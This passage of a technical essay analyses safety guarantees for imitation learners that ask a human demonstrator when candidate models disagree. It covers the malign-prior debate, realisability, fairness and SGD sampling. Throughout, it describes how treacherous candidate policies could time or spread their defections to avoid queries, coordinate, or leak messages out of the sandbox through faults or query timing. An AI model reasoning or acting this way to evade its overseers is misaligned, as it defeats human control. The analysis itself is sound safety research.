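Cohen also tried a more abstract argument. If data from a true model, μ₀, usually lead the learner to favour some treacherous model, μ₁, then by the same reasoning data from μ₁ would lead it to favour another treacherous model, μ₂, and so on without end. Christiano thought the sequence stops at μ₁, because μ₁ wins by replacing a poor simplicity prior with a better one and using that to find the truth sooner, and this improvement isn't available a second time.

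The choice of programming language also matters at this scale. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* notes that changing the universal machine changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. That constant doesn't matter in a limit theorem, but if the choice of language makes the treacherous programs 100 bits shorter relative to the others, it accounts for the whole factor of 2^100.

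### Would treacherous candidates take turns?

If the ratio is large, the number of queries depends on how the defections are spread over time. Cohen expected them to cluster, because some moments are much better for treachery than others. If one in a hundred of the surviving treacherous candidates defected at each good moment, reducing their weight by a factor of 2^100 would take about 6,900 queries, compared with 10³⁰ queries if they defected one at a time.

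Christiano thought competent candidates wouldn't make the mistake of clustering their defections. A defection at a popular moment only triggers a query, so a candidate does better to choose a less attractive moment with a lower risk of discovery. In his example, the builder can make at most a billion queries and there are two billion competent treacherous candidates. The learner must then query with probability no more than one half on at least one of the two billion best opportunities. A candidate could defect there, so the builder should expect to lose at least half the value of the two-billionth-best opportunity. He admitted that the argument wasn't fully formal.

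Cohen answered that the candidates commit first and the learner then queries wherever one in the top set has defected, so it doesn't ration its queries among opportunities to defect. A treacherous candidate that understands this, and can see that α is low enough for π^d to stay in the top set, has no moment when defecting would succeed. It can settle for shifting a little probability between actions the demonstrator might take anyway, or it can wait in case other candidates use up the demonstrator's patience. Spreading out defections is a public good among treacherous candidates, because each defection uses up some of that patience, which helps the others, but the candidate that defects gains nothing.

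Evan Hubinger saw no reason why such candidates couldn't coordinate, because the class contains some that cooperate for whatever reason, and these might outlast the rest. Cohen replied that building in a cooperative disposition takes extra bits, and that candidates do better when they let others make the sacrifice. Another reader, Ofer, suggested that shared goals could replace coordination, because a candidate might prefer almost any other candidate's success to a 99.9% chance that the experiment ends. Cohen thought that a few would, but that most would see little value in a world run for another candidate's goal.

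Both sides of this argument assume that the candidates reason about the learner. A program with a fixed defection date doesn't, and if the variants with spare bits include one for every date, their defection dates are spread out from the start. Cohen's weaker standard might allow for some of this. He cared about the long-run share of steps that need a query, and he was willing to count a defection as defeated if it came late enough and still triggered a query.

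### If treachery is so likely, are we in a simulation?

In response to the worry about large ratios, Kosoy argued that ε/δ should be large only if the hypothesis that hostile simulators run our world compresses our observations unusually well. In that case we very probably are in such a simulation, which would be a more serious problem than a badly chosen threshold.

Christiano rejected the second half. The shortest program that predicts well on a given computer probably reasons about which aspects of reality matter for its predictions and concentrates on those. That focus can be why it is short, and its success doesn't show that reality works the way the program does.

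Kosoy later withdrew the argument. A hypothesis about the world has to specify the laws of physics and also where in that world the learner's data come from, which she calls the bridge rules. Simulators who want to influence decisions have a reason to choose the places where somebody is using a powerful predictor. Their hypothesis therefore needs fewer bits for the bridge rules, because it explains why the learner is in such a place.

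She then sketched a prior that would remove this advantage. It draws the physics from the universal prior, which gives longer descriptions lower probability. It draws the bridge rules as a random finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states, which processes the output of the physics. The expected number of states is high, so complex bridge rules do little to lower a hypothesis's probability, and the simulators gain little from having simpler ones.

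Christiano had considered something similar and found a problem with giant universes that carry out every possible computation, where simple bridge rules pick out the one somebody wants. Kosoy argued that her version makes this improbable, because the chance of drawing a suitable automaton falls much faster than 2^(−length) as the program gets longer. Christiano remained uneasy, since an attacker needs only one flaw that the designer missed. Kosoy was more optimistic because she thought most flaws in a prior would raise ε and δ together, but neither of them offered a proof.

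### Simplicity priors that favour the attacker

The same question comes up in the wider debate about whether the universal prior is malign. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (April 2025), Cole Wyeth quotes Wei Dai's comparison of two universes with the same laws of physics. In one, a planet uses the universal prior to make predictions. In the other, a civilisation runs a trillion simulations of the first universe and interferes with them at crucial moments. The shortest program for the real planet's data contains the laws, the starting conditions and a pointer to the planet. For a simulated planet, it contains the same laws, different starting conditions and a pointer to the simulation. The two programs are about equally long, so Dai concludes that the simulations together far outweigh the real planet in the prior.

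The multiplication by a trillion is doubtful. If none of the trillion simulations has a shorter address than the rest, picking one out takes about 40 bits. That reduces its weight by a factor of a trillion, which cancels the gain. A commenter on Wyeth's post also denies that a trillion simulations get a trillion times the weight of one.

Wyeth thinks the answer depends on whether the laws of the simulators' universe take more bits to describe than a pointer to our predictor. He isn't sure whether they do, but doubts that the pointer takes many more bits than the laws. He also thinks the simulators' influence fades. Their hypothesis has to specify when they will interfere, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. Such moments therefore become rarer, and the predictor eventually learns that nobody interferes, though this could take many years.

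He lists several other obstacles. The simulators' universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life without that life being specified in advance. Life probably has to appear quite early, because a pointer to a very late time is long. The inhabitants need a lot of computing power, must care about influencing universes they can never visit, and may have to coordinate with other simulators who have different aims. Wyeth found no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guessed that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

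Choosing a different prior may not avoid the problem. David Matolcsi argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the argument depends little on the universal prior, and that a more general argument can replace it. A commenter under Wyeth's post similarly claims that any prior that is wrong by a few orders of magnitude will probably overrate some civilisation that could exploit the mistake. Wyeth replied that his obstacles apply to those versions too.

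In another exchange there, one reader proposed a predictor closer to what a builder could run, which considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. This predictor is computable, and its total error exceeds that of any efficient program in the class by at most that program's length in bits. The reader took this as good evidence that it would behave sanely. A critic raised the same objection as Demski, that a treacherous program can stay within such a limit and still choose when to make its error. The critic would perhaps pay $400 for a post explaining why such limits rule out inner optimisers. The two also disagreed, as Cohen and Christiano had, about whether a general learning program that works out the world could be shorter than a direct description of it.

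### Raising the threshold later

Examples from the demonstrator can't determine ε/δ, so the builder has to set α by judgement. The demonstrator will notice the extra queries if α is too low, but setting it too high causes no visible problems until the treacherous candidates defect.

This puts pressure on the builder to raise α over time. Cohen mentioned that a treacherous candidate might still have a chance if the operators quietly raised α after the billionth query. In Holtman's class there are no queries before the fatal step, but a builder might still tire of consulting ten billion candidates for every action. Raising α from 10^(−11) to 10^(−9) would cut the top set to a billion and leave π^d outside it with 90% probability.

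## Checking the assumptions about the demonstrator and the setting

A low threshold can keep π^d in the top set only if π^d is one of the candidates. The bounds on whole histories also assume that the world responds the same way whoever acts, and that asking the demonstrator does no harm. The builder has to check these conditions separately for each application, because the learner may seem to work normally even when one fails.

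### When the demonstrator isn't among the candidates

A learner that models the whole world can hardly satisfy realisability, because it is part of the world and an exact model would have to contain the learner and its model. Cohen pointed out in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, where he announced the result, that an imitator doesn't have this problem because it can be bigger than the demonstrator it models.

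A class can be large enough to include the right model and still omit it, and the theorems don't cover a class that contains only an approximation of that model.

The travel agency example shows what can go wrong when the candidates come close to the demonstrator's policy but don't include it. Suppose the agent says yes to a client's Michelin-star question half the time, while the candidates allow only 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Her first no eliminates the value 1. The other two values are equally close to the truth, so each further answer doubles the odds of one against the other, in a random direction. Considering this question alone, the learner queries a third of the time while both values are in the top set. With α = 10^(−14), as in the experiment, a value drops out when it is 47 doublings behind, which takes about 47² = 2,209 queries on average. The learner then stops querying because the top set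 has only one member. Since it learns only from queries, it never corrects itself and keeps saying yes either a third or two thirds of the time. To the demonstrator, this looks the same as a learner that has learned her policy.

It is worse if a treacherous policy is nearer to the truth than any honest one. Suppose the demonstrator pays 97% of a firm's invoices and sends 3% for a fraud check. The class has two candidates with equal prior weights:

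- The honest candidate pays 90% and checks 10%.
- The treacherous candidate has her probabilities exactly right for the first 1,000 invoices, and then transfers the firm's savings to an outside account.

The learner first watches her handle 1,000 invoices. If she pays 970 and checks 30, the evidence favours the treacherous candidate by a factor of

(0.97/0.90)^970 × (0.03/0.10)^30 ≈ 7 × 10¹⁵.

Even with α = 10^(−10), the honest candidate leaves the top set after about 630 invoices. At invoice 1,001 only the treacherous candidate is in the top set, and the learner transfers the savings without asking. Lowering α only delays the honest candidate's exclusion, because its relative weight shrinks exponentially for as long as the treacherous candidate waits. If π^d were in the class, it would predict as well as the treacherous candidate and keep its relative weight.

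The proof that π^d stays in the top set depends on the inverse of its weight not rising on average. The honest candidate here fails this condition, because the first answer multiplies the inverse of its weight by 0.97 × 0.935/0.90 + 0.03 × 0.065/0.10 = 1.027 on average, and later answers multiply it by more.

The same calculation shows how good an approximation would have to be. Suppose one honest candidate, with prior weight w, gives every action at least 1/(1 + ε) of the demonstrator's probability, in every history. The inverse of its weight then grows by a factor of at most 1 + ε per query on average, and the chance that its weight falls to α within n queries is at most

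(1 + ε)ⁿ × α/w.

With w = 0.1, α = 0.001 and ε = 0.001, this is 2.7% for 1,000 queries. For 5,000 queries the formula exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. The candidate would also have to give dangerous actions almost as little probability as she does, or its veto would be weaker than hers. Nobody can claim that a model of a person is accurate to a tenth of a percent, least of all in situations nobody has seen yet.

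Some failures of realisability are easy to notice. If the demonstrator takes an action that every candidate gave probability zero, all the weights become zero and the learner can't continue. A builder who keeps collecting the travel agent's answers after the queries stop will also notice that half of them are yes, while the surviving candidate predicts a third or two thirds. But a builder who runs the same check on the payments learner will find nothing wrong, because the treacherous candidate predicts perfectly until it defects.

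### Candidates that leave some probabilities open

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism uses sets of probability distributions instead of single ones, and evaluates a course of action by its worst case in the set. One hypothesis could be that the demonstrator pays between 90% and 99% of invoices, checks the rest and never transfers the savings. The demonstrator's real policy satisfies this hypothesis even though nobody has written that policy down.

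The agreement rule could use such a set directly. The lowest probabilities in the set are 0.90 for paying, 0.01 for a check and 0 for the transfer, so the learner would query the remaining 9% of the time and never make the transfer on its own. It would keep querying at that rate until a narrower hypothesis replaced this one.

It is hard to weigh a set against the evidence, because a set doesn't give an answer a single probability. If the learner scores the set by the lowest probability any member gives, the set loses weight to an exact treacherous candidate, as the honest candidate did above. If it scores by the highest, the set never falls behind, but neither does the set of all possible policies, which would make the learner query for ever because its lowest probability for every action is 0. A workable rule has to penalise vague sets, but not so much that an honest one loses to an exact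 treacherous candidate.

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano expected that a better limit on queries would probably also require giving up realisability. He knew Kosoy hoped to do this with infra-Bayesianism, but was fairly uncertain whether it would work. Kosoy expected the learner to find a hypothesis about only the parts of reality it has the computing resources to model. She has continued to work on learning with sets of distributions, including with Alexander Appel in 2025. One of the hypotheses must still contain the truth, but this is much easier to satisfy with a set than with an exact policy.

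### Asking about unfamiliar situations

Another approach limits how complicated the demonstrator's policy can be and assumes that her advice carries over to similar situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that sees a situation in each round and either acts or asks. Let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x. The learner never observes this probability. It has to make the product over all rounds, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, nearly as high as the demonstrator would. The assumption about similar situations, called local generalisation, is

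|μ(x, π^d(x)) − μ(x, π^d(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖.

Doing in x what the demonstrator would do in x′ therefore changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant.

This assumption isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question goes to zero, then in the worst case the learner is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the demonstrator would certainly have avoided. In their proof, they divide a line of situations into short sections and choose the safe action separately for each, so an answer about one section doesn't help with the others.

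For example, suppose L = 1 and there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and two possible actions in each section. A learner that asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, and each adds a 1-in-40,000 chance of catastrophe on average. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The problem becomes solvable if the policy class is limited, for example to one with finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The class of all policies of the form "approve the invoice if it is below some amount" has VC dimension 1, although it contains a policy for every real number. That is too many for Cohen and colleagues' method, which requires a countable Π with a positive weight on each policy. With finite VC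 dimension, the theorem also requires that the situations not be too concentrated in one place. Under a stricter limit, finite Littlestone dimension, the problem is solvable even if an adversary chooses every situation.

An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and the learner takes it only if the demonstrator has already given that same action in a sufficiently similar situation. Otherwise the learner asks the demonstrator. The algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. As the number of rounds T grows, both the added chance of catastrophe and the share of rounds in which the learner asks go to zero.

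The theorem still requires the demonstrator's policy to be in a known class. But the second part of the method gives some protection without this assumption. In the payments example, the treacherous candidate proposes the transfer at invoice 1,001. The demonstrator has never made such a transfer, so the learner finds no similar case on record and asks her, even though the treacherous candidate has nearly all the weight. A veto based on her recorded answers doesn't require a correct model of her.

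How much this veto helps depends on the measure of similarity. If she regularly pays a supplier £5,000 and the measure ignores account numbers, a treacherous candidate can propose paying £5,000 to a different account without being vetoed. The theorem also assumes that she always does the same thing in the same situation, which the travel agent doesn't.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a learner that has to earn reward as well as avoid disaster, in a world with infinitely many states and no resets. The learner can fall short of the demonstrator by ending up in worse states than she would or by choosing worse actions in the states it reaches, and guaranteed avoidance of catastrophe limits both losses. The learner's average reward per step approaches the demonstrator's, and the share of steps on which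 it asks for help goes to zero. Kosoy's 2019 delegating agent also had a guarantee about reward, but only for a finite number of states.

The rates are very slow when a situation takes many numbers to describe. With n numbers and T steps, the bound on questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the bound on added catastrophe falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), leaving out constants and logarithms. For n = 10 and a million steps, the first expression is about 530,000, so the learner may have to ask at more than half of the steps. The second reaches 1% only after 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that recorded demonstrations could improve the bounds considerably, since their learner starts with none. They also assume that the learner measures similarity perfectly, which amounts to assuming a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, something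 nobody has built.

### Predicting harm instead of imitating

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the top set to theories about the world instead of policies. Another system proposes actions, and a guardrail rejects those that are too likely to cause harm. The guardrail uses the highest probability of harm given by any theory in the top set, which can't be too low if the set contains the true theory. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

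This guarantee doesn't need a demonstrator, but it does need the true theory of the world to have positive prior weight, which brings back the problem that the learner is part of the world. Cohen had suggested a way around this in his 2021 announcement. If the walls of the computer don't break while the learner runs, then "the world" and "the world outside the computer, given that the walls hold" make the same predictions. A Bayesian learner can therefore use the second, which doesn't contain the learner, as its true model.

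Bengio and colleagues note that if the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the true theory is missing from the candidates, the posterior weight moves to the theories closest to it in relative entropy. This extends their convergence result but not their bound on harm, because the closest theory can be badly wrong about rare events. Suppose each observation consists of a fair coin toss and an independent harm with a probability of one in a thousand. One theory is right about the coin but puts the probability of harm at one in a million. Its relative entropy from the truth is about 0.006 per observation. Another theory is right about the harm but gives the coin a 60% chance of heads, and its relative entropy is about 0.020. The evidence therefore increasingly favours the theory that underestimates the harm as observations accumulate.

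They tested the guardrail on a simulated machine with ten levers, where pulling a lever earns a random reward and a reward above a set limit makes the machine explode. The 1,024 theories started with equal weights and included the true one. With α close to 0 the guardrail rejected almost everything, and with α close to 1 it rejected little and the machine often exploded. Because the true theory was included, the experiment tests the choice of α when realisability holds and doesn't test what happens when it fails. One of the open problems they list is deriving bounds from partial theories, so that no single model would have to be right about everything.

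### Fairness and what the demonstrator knows

The query record lists a value q_k for each step k, which is 1 if the demonstrator chose the action and 0 if the learner did. Cohen and colleagues call an environment fair if the probability of the next observation doesn't depend on the query record, including its latest entry. A demonstrator is fair if her action probabilities don't depend on the query record from earlier steps.

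The bound on each step holds without the fairness assumption. A candidate policy may depend on the query record, so the policy of a demonstrator who behaves differently after watching the machine can still be in Π, and her veto still works. But without fairness, the theorems no longer compare the learner's run with the history that would have occurred if she had done everything herself.

Fairness can fail even when the learner's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose one invoice in a hundred is fraudulent. A colleague phones to warn the demonstrator about each fraudulent invoice, and she always rejects it. The learner sees the invoices but doesn't hear the calls, so she appears to reject one invoice in a hundred at random. A learner that has mastered this policy pays 99% of invoices, including 99% of the fraudulent ones. Over a hundred invoices, it has a 63% chance of paying at least one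 fraudulent invoice, which the demonstrator never did.

The environment is unfair here because the demonstrator's payment is evidence that the invoice is genuine, while the learner's isn't. Cohen and colleagues describe fairness roughly as having no access to the imitator's internals. Nobody in this example has such access, so that description is too weak. The builder also has to ensure that the learner sees everything relevant that the demonstrator sees, or that her extra information has no bearing on what happens next.

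Plaut and colleagues' two methods don't avoid this problem. Their 2025 paper, for example, assumes that the learner observes the full state and that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A builder can test for unfairness by assigning some invoices to the demonstrator at random and comparing the results. Here, 1% of the invoices the learner pays would turn out to be fraudulent. If the demonstrator had the same fraud rate, the probability that she would pay 300 invoices without a single fraud would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation for that result. But the builder can detect the difference only after the learner has paid some fraudulent invoices, so the test can't prevent a harm that must not happen even once.

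### When the same action has different physical effects

An action taken by the demonstrator and the same action taken by the machine are different physical events, even if both are recorded under the same name. Suppose a demonstrator starts an industrial press every morning from a console across the room. While she is at the console, she can't be under the press. The learner can start the press at any time and can't see where she is standing. Every candidate, including π^d, gives "start the press" a high probability in the morning, so the learner doesn't ask her. One morning, it starts the press while she is cleaning it. Her veto didn't help because she would have taken the same action, which would have been safe if she had taken it herself.

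Koen Holtman's example of candidates that kill the demonstrator raises a further problem, because a dead demonstrator does nothing, and a learner that does nothing from then on imitates her correctly. It makes no errors after the killing, so a theorem about convergence still holds. To see that something has gone badly wrong, we have to compare this history with the one in which she did everything herself and stayed alive, and that comparison depends on fairness.

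If the learner queries a dead demonstrator, its records may still show an answer, such as "no action" or whatever somebody else enters at her keyboard. Bengio and colleagues analyse a similar problem with records of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the records show harm. While the recording works, the two theories make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. Once the recording fails, the data favour the second theory. If α is low enough, both theories are very likely to stay in the top set until then. The guardrail can therefore block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided the first theory counts tampering as harm.

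The agreement rule can provide the same protection for the demonstrator's answers. If she would never disable her own keyboard, the rule blocks that action because π^d wouldn't take it. But this works only if the tampering is recognisable as an action she wouldn't take, which the start of the press is not.

### Whether it is safe to wait

In Cohen and colleagues' formal setting, a query takes a single step, like any other action, and the world doesn't change while the demonstrator thinks. This is close enough to the truth for restaurant recommendations. But a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres if its supervisor needs two seconds to answer. The consequences of an action then depend on whether the learner had to wait for it, so the environment isn't fair.

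A treacherous candidate in the top set could also exploit the delay by using its veto to force a query while the car is overtaking. It would lose weight when the demonstrator answered, but by then the car might have crashed. The guarantee that queries become rare doesn't help, because waiting has to be safe at every step where a candidate might force a query.

The usual remedy is for the learner to take a default action, such as slowing down, while it waits. The agreement rule doesn't determine this action, so the builder has to show separately that the action is safe.

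Christiano's worry about many systems stopping at once makes this harder, because a default that is safe for one machine may be unsafe for thousands. Suppose 10,000 learners share the same candidates and training, and an unusual event makes all of them query on the same morning. If 50 people each answer one query a minute, the last learner waits 200 minutes. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy replied that one needn't start with so many systems, and could instead start with a single AI project that researches how to organise the world and leave the problem of coordinating the rest to it.

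Frequent interruptions can also change the demonstrator. If she handles only 4% of requests, as in the travel-agency experiment, she may lose her feel for the clients and give worse answers than if she had done all the work. Hoque and colleagues (2021), whose experiments Cohen and colleagues review, note that several queries in a row are often more convenient for a demonstrator than the same number spread out. Hoque and colleagues' imitator starts querying when its estimated error passes one threshold and stops only when the estimate falls below a lower one. This produces more queries but fewer interruptions.

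### The demonstrator's own mistakes

The guarantees are relative to the demonstrator, so the learner repeats her mistakes, and it may make them much sooner because machines work faster. Suppose she sends a payment to the wrong account once in 100,000 invoices. At 100 invoices a day, she does this about once in 1,000 days. A learner that copies her exactly and handles 10,000 invoices a day does it about once in ten days. The theorems count steps, so ten days of the learner's work count the same as 1,000 days of hers. She can also notice a mistake and change her habits before she makes another. The learner copies this too, but only if it finds out about its mistakes as she would have.

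Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the quality of the demonstrator. If she is bound to cause a catastrophe eventually, a learner that does nearly as well has achieved little. They think high-stakes applications should have a demonstrator who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

Many copies of one person could have problems that the person doesn't. Christiano was interested in using the imitator to simulate HCH, an imagined setup where a person answers a question with the help of copies of herself, who can consult further copies. He doubted that even a faithful simulation of HCH would be aligned. He also thought that ε, the allowed relative increase in the risk of catastrophe, might have to be as small as 1/N with N copies. If each of a million copies multiplies the overall risk by 1.001, the total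 increase is a factor of 1.001^1,000,000, or about 10⁴³⁴, which makes the guarantee meaningless. If each copy instead raises the risk by one part in a million, the factor is about 2.7.

### What the candidates do while they run

The theorems treat a candidate as a mathematical function that affects the world only through the probabilities it gives to actions. In practice, the learner has to run a program to find those probabilities, and running it uses electricity, produces heat, takes time and writes to memory. A treacherous program that found a fault in the computer might alter the posterior weights or send a message over the network. It wouldn't need to be in the top set to do this, because the learner runs every candidate to update its weight. The demonstrator's veto applies only to actions on the list, so it can't prevent this.

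Cohen's remark about the walls of the computer shows that a learner can have a correct model if the walls hold. Making them hold is a separate engineering task. The builder can run each candidate in an isolated environment with no network access and fixed limits on time and memory. Fixed response times also help, because otherwise a candidate could signal to someone outside by varying how fast it computes.

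Queries can carry information in the same way. A candidate in the top set influences when the learner queries the demonstrator, so the pattern of queries over 1,000 steps could in principle encode up to 1,000 bits. A fair demonstrator doesn't react to this pattern, but a real person might see meaning in it. Sending a message this way reduces the candidate's posterior weight, because the candidate has to disagree with the others to cause a query, but a short message may reduce it only a little.

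## Applying the rule to neural networks

The agreement rule needs a list of candidates with a posterior weight for each, but the usual way of training a neural network, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), doesn't produce such a list. SGD starts with random values for the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes. It measures the network's error on a small batch of examples, changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats this with new batches. This produces one network, with no record of the other parameter settings that would fit the examples just as well.

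### A policy that training never finds has no veto

Evan Hubinger dropped his first objection to *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, but he still thought most of the danger lies in the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating. A Bayesian learner tracks how well every candidate performs. Hubinger expected builders to use local search instead because it achieves more with the same compute. Local search only moves from one model to a slightly different one. He thought of SGD as roughly picking the candidate with the highest posterior weight, given some built-in preference for simplicity.

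In the payments example, a search for the single best candidate returns the treacherous candidate A, and the learner transfers the firm's savings. Realisability still holds, because some setting of the parameters reproduces π^d. But π^d can prevent the transfer only if the learner computes what π^d would do, and it doesn't, because training never found those parameters. Hubinger called it "cold comfort" that a correct model exists if the search doesn't find it.

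Cohen replied that any search good enough to produce a generally intelligent predictor would find every model that a person could think of. Science requires coming up with many hypotheses and designing experiments to distinguish between them, so a system that stopped at the easiest model to find couldn't do science. Hubinger answered that SGD doesn't have to do science itself as long as it can find a network that does, just as evolution produced people without being an intelligent predictor.

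Cohen then suggested that a trained network might compare very different models of the world each time it runs. Even if this is right, it doesn't restore the veto, because those models would be inside the network, where its own computation determines how much each one counts, and the builder couldn't apply a threshold α to them. Cohen also mentioned replacing ordinary networks with learning algorithms that have proven error bounds, such as Gated Linear Networks, but Hubinger doubted that these would help.

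Vanessa Kosoy rejected the sharp contrast between SGD and Bayesian learning. She expects any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian updating, meaning that the number of examples it needs has a good bound relative to some rich prior. Someone would still have to prove such a bound for a particular algorithm and then add a threshold. Hubinger agreed that SGD must be doing something approximately Bayesian, but saw no easy way to get the top N candidates instead of only the best one.

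Paul Christiano worried about how much computation the resulting learner would need. He thought efficient algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so consulting many would multiply the computation needed for every action. With α = 0.001, the top set can hold 1,000 networks, and the learner would have to run all of them at each step. Kosoy replied that an efficient algorithm can probably consider several hypotheses, since a malign hypothesis is an efficient algorithm and considers at least two, itself and the world it is attacking. Christiano asked whether anyone knows how to write down such an algorithm. He added that the malign hypothesis may have the easier task, because it can reason about a short list without maintaining a distribution broad enough to include the truth.

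### How closely training resembles Bayesian sampling

SGD may be less like a search for the best candidate than Hubinger supposed. If it returned candidates roughly in proportion to their posterior weights, a builder could train many networks from different random starts and use them as a sample of the plausible candidates.

The theory supports this only under restrictive conditions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant step size, which moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it. With the right settings, the points it visits while bouncing approximate samples from the posterior near that optimum. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample from the posterior if the noise in its steps had the right strength, were equally strong in every direction, and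 stayed the same throughout.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds suitable noise on purpose. *MCMC* (2025) contrasts the aims of the two methods: SGD looks for one set of parameters that minimises the error, while SGLD draws samples from the posterior. Each step of SGLD is

θ ← θ + (η/2) × ∇[log p(θ) + (|D|/|B|) × log p(B | θ)] + √η × ξ.

Here θ stands for the parameters, η for a small step size, p(θ) for the prior, B for the current batch, D for all the data, and ξ for fresh random noise. A step takes about as much computation as an ordinary SGD step, but *BayesDLL* (2023) points out that saving every sample becomes a burden when a network has many parameters. At two bytes per parameter, 1,000 samples of a network with a hundred billion parameters would take up 200 terabytes.

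The samples may also be too similar to be useful. If π^d and a treacherous policy have very different parameters, and the networks in between fit the data badly, a run that starts near one may take impractically long to reach the other. Its samples would then be small variations on a single policy.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the resemblance by training the same small network a million times. It had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits. Each run stopped when the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly. The researchers then recorded its answers on 100 other images and counted each distinct set of answers as a different function. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible sets.

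For comparison, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which approximates the posterior of a very wide network without training one. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under either method, and the probabilities the two methods gave each of these functions were typically within a factor of ten of each other. The average error on the 100 images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The two methods' probabilities were also strongly correlated for other types of network, other variants of SGD, and other data such as film reviews.

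For tasks like these, training again from a new random start is roughly like drawing another candidate from the posterior. Kosoy had suggested using this kind of Gaussian process to measure a network's confidence, and the result gives her idea some support. But the choice of approximation matters, because the neural tangent kernel, which models gradient descent with infinitely small steps, missed functions that made up about a third of SGD's probability.

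The experiment can't show whether SGD would find π^d rather than a treacherous policy, because it identifies a function only by its answers on 100 images of the same kind as the training images. It would treat two policies as the same function if they differed only in some other situation. In addition, the other 2.3% of SGD runs ended in functions that never appeared among the million Bayesian samples. These missing functions hardly matter for predicting the average error, but they would matter a great deal for bounding the probability of a one-in-a-billion event.

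Even perfect sampling is unlikely to include π^d unless its posterior weight is substantial. A candidate with weight w is missing from n independent samples with probability (1 − w)ⁿ, so the builder needs about 3/w networks for a 95% chance of including it. This means 29 networks for a weight of 0.1 and about 3,000 for a weight of 0.001, while a weight of 2^(−100) would require an infeasible number.

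In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied a smaller system, where they could calculate more. Their networks learned functions of seven bits, which have only 128 possible inputs. To estimate the prior, the researchers set a network's parameters at random 10⁸ times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of a function with complexity K fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, much like the weights that Cohen and colleagues give to programs.

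They combined this prior with a measure of how well functions of each complexity fit the data to predict how complex the functions found by SGD would be. The predictions matched the main trends across 1,000 random starts and training sets. When they drew the random parameters from a wider range, the bias towards simple functions weakened, and the trained networks did worse on simple targets.

For standard image data, the researchers could show only a qualitative resemblance, because the networks were too big for the full calculation. They also think that much of the progress in foundation models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds during training. The Bayesian picture therefore has the least support for the kind of system where a treacherous policy would be most worrying.

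### Networks that make the same mistakes

Kosoy listed several ways to obtain more than one plausible network. The builder could train from different random starts, add noise to gradient descent and let a population of networks evolve, or fit a mixture of several networks at once. She stressed that the learner doesn't have to find every candidate, as long as it finds the true one. She hoped that if training finds a hypothesis that itself finds a second one, training also finds the second, but she didn't know how to prove this.

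Hubinger objected that networks from the same training process behave too much alike. He pointed to evidence that large networks have low variance, meaning that their predictions change little from one training run to the next, and that the variance will probably keep falling as networks grow. Low variance improves accuracy, but it weakens an ensemble that relies on disagreement. For example, if each of five networks has an independent 10% chance of proposing a harmful action in some situation, the chance that all five propose it is 0.001%. If the same cause leads all five to propose it, that chance is still 10%.

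Even models from different companies make many of the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two language models both got wrong and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer:

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
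| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

A learner that queried whenever two typical Helm models disagreed would therefore miss about 60% of the errors they both make. Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of all questions.

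The researchers also had 20 language models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. In a simulated job market, each of 20 firms chose a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of the applicants. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had judged independently, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the agreement may be justified, since some applicants are a poor fit, but it shows that consulting a twentieth model adds little.

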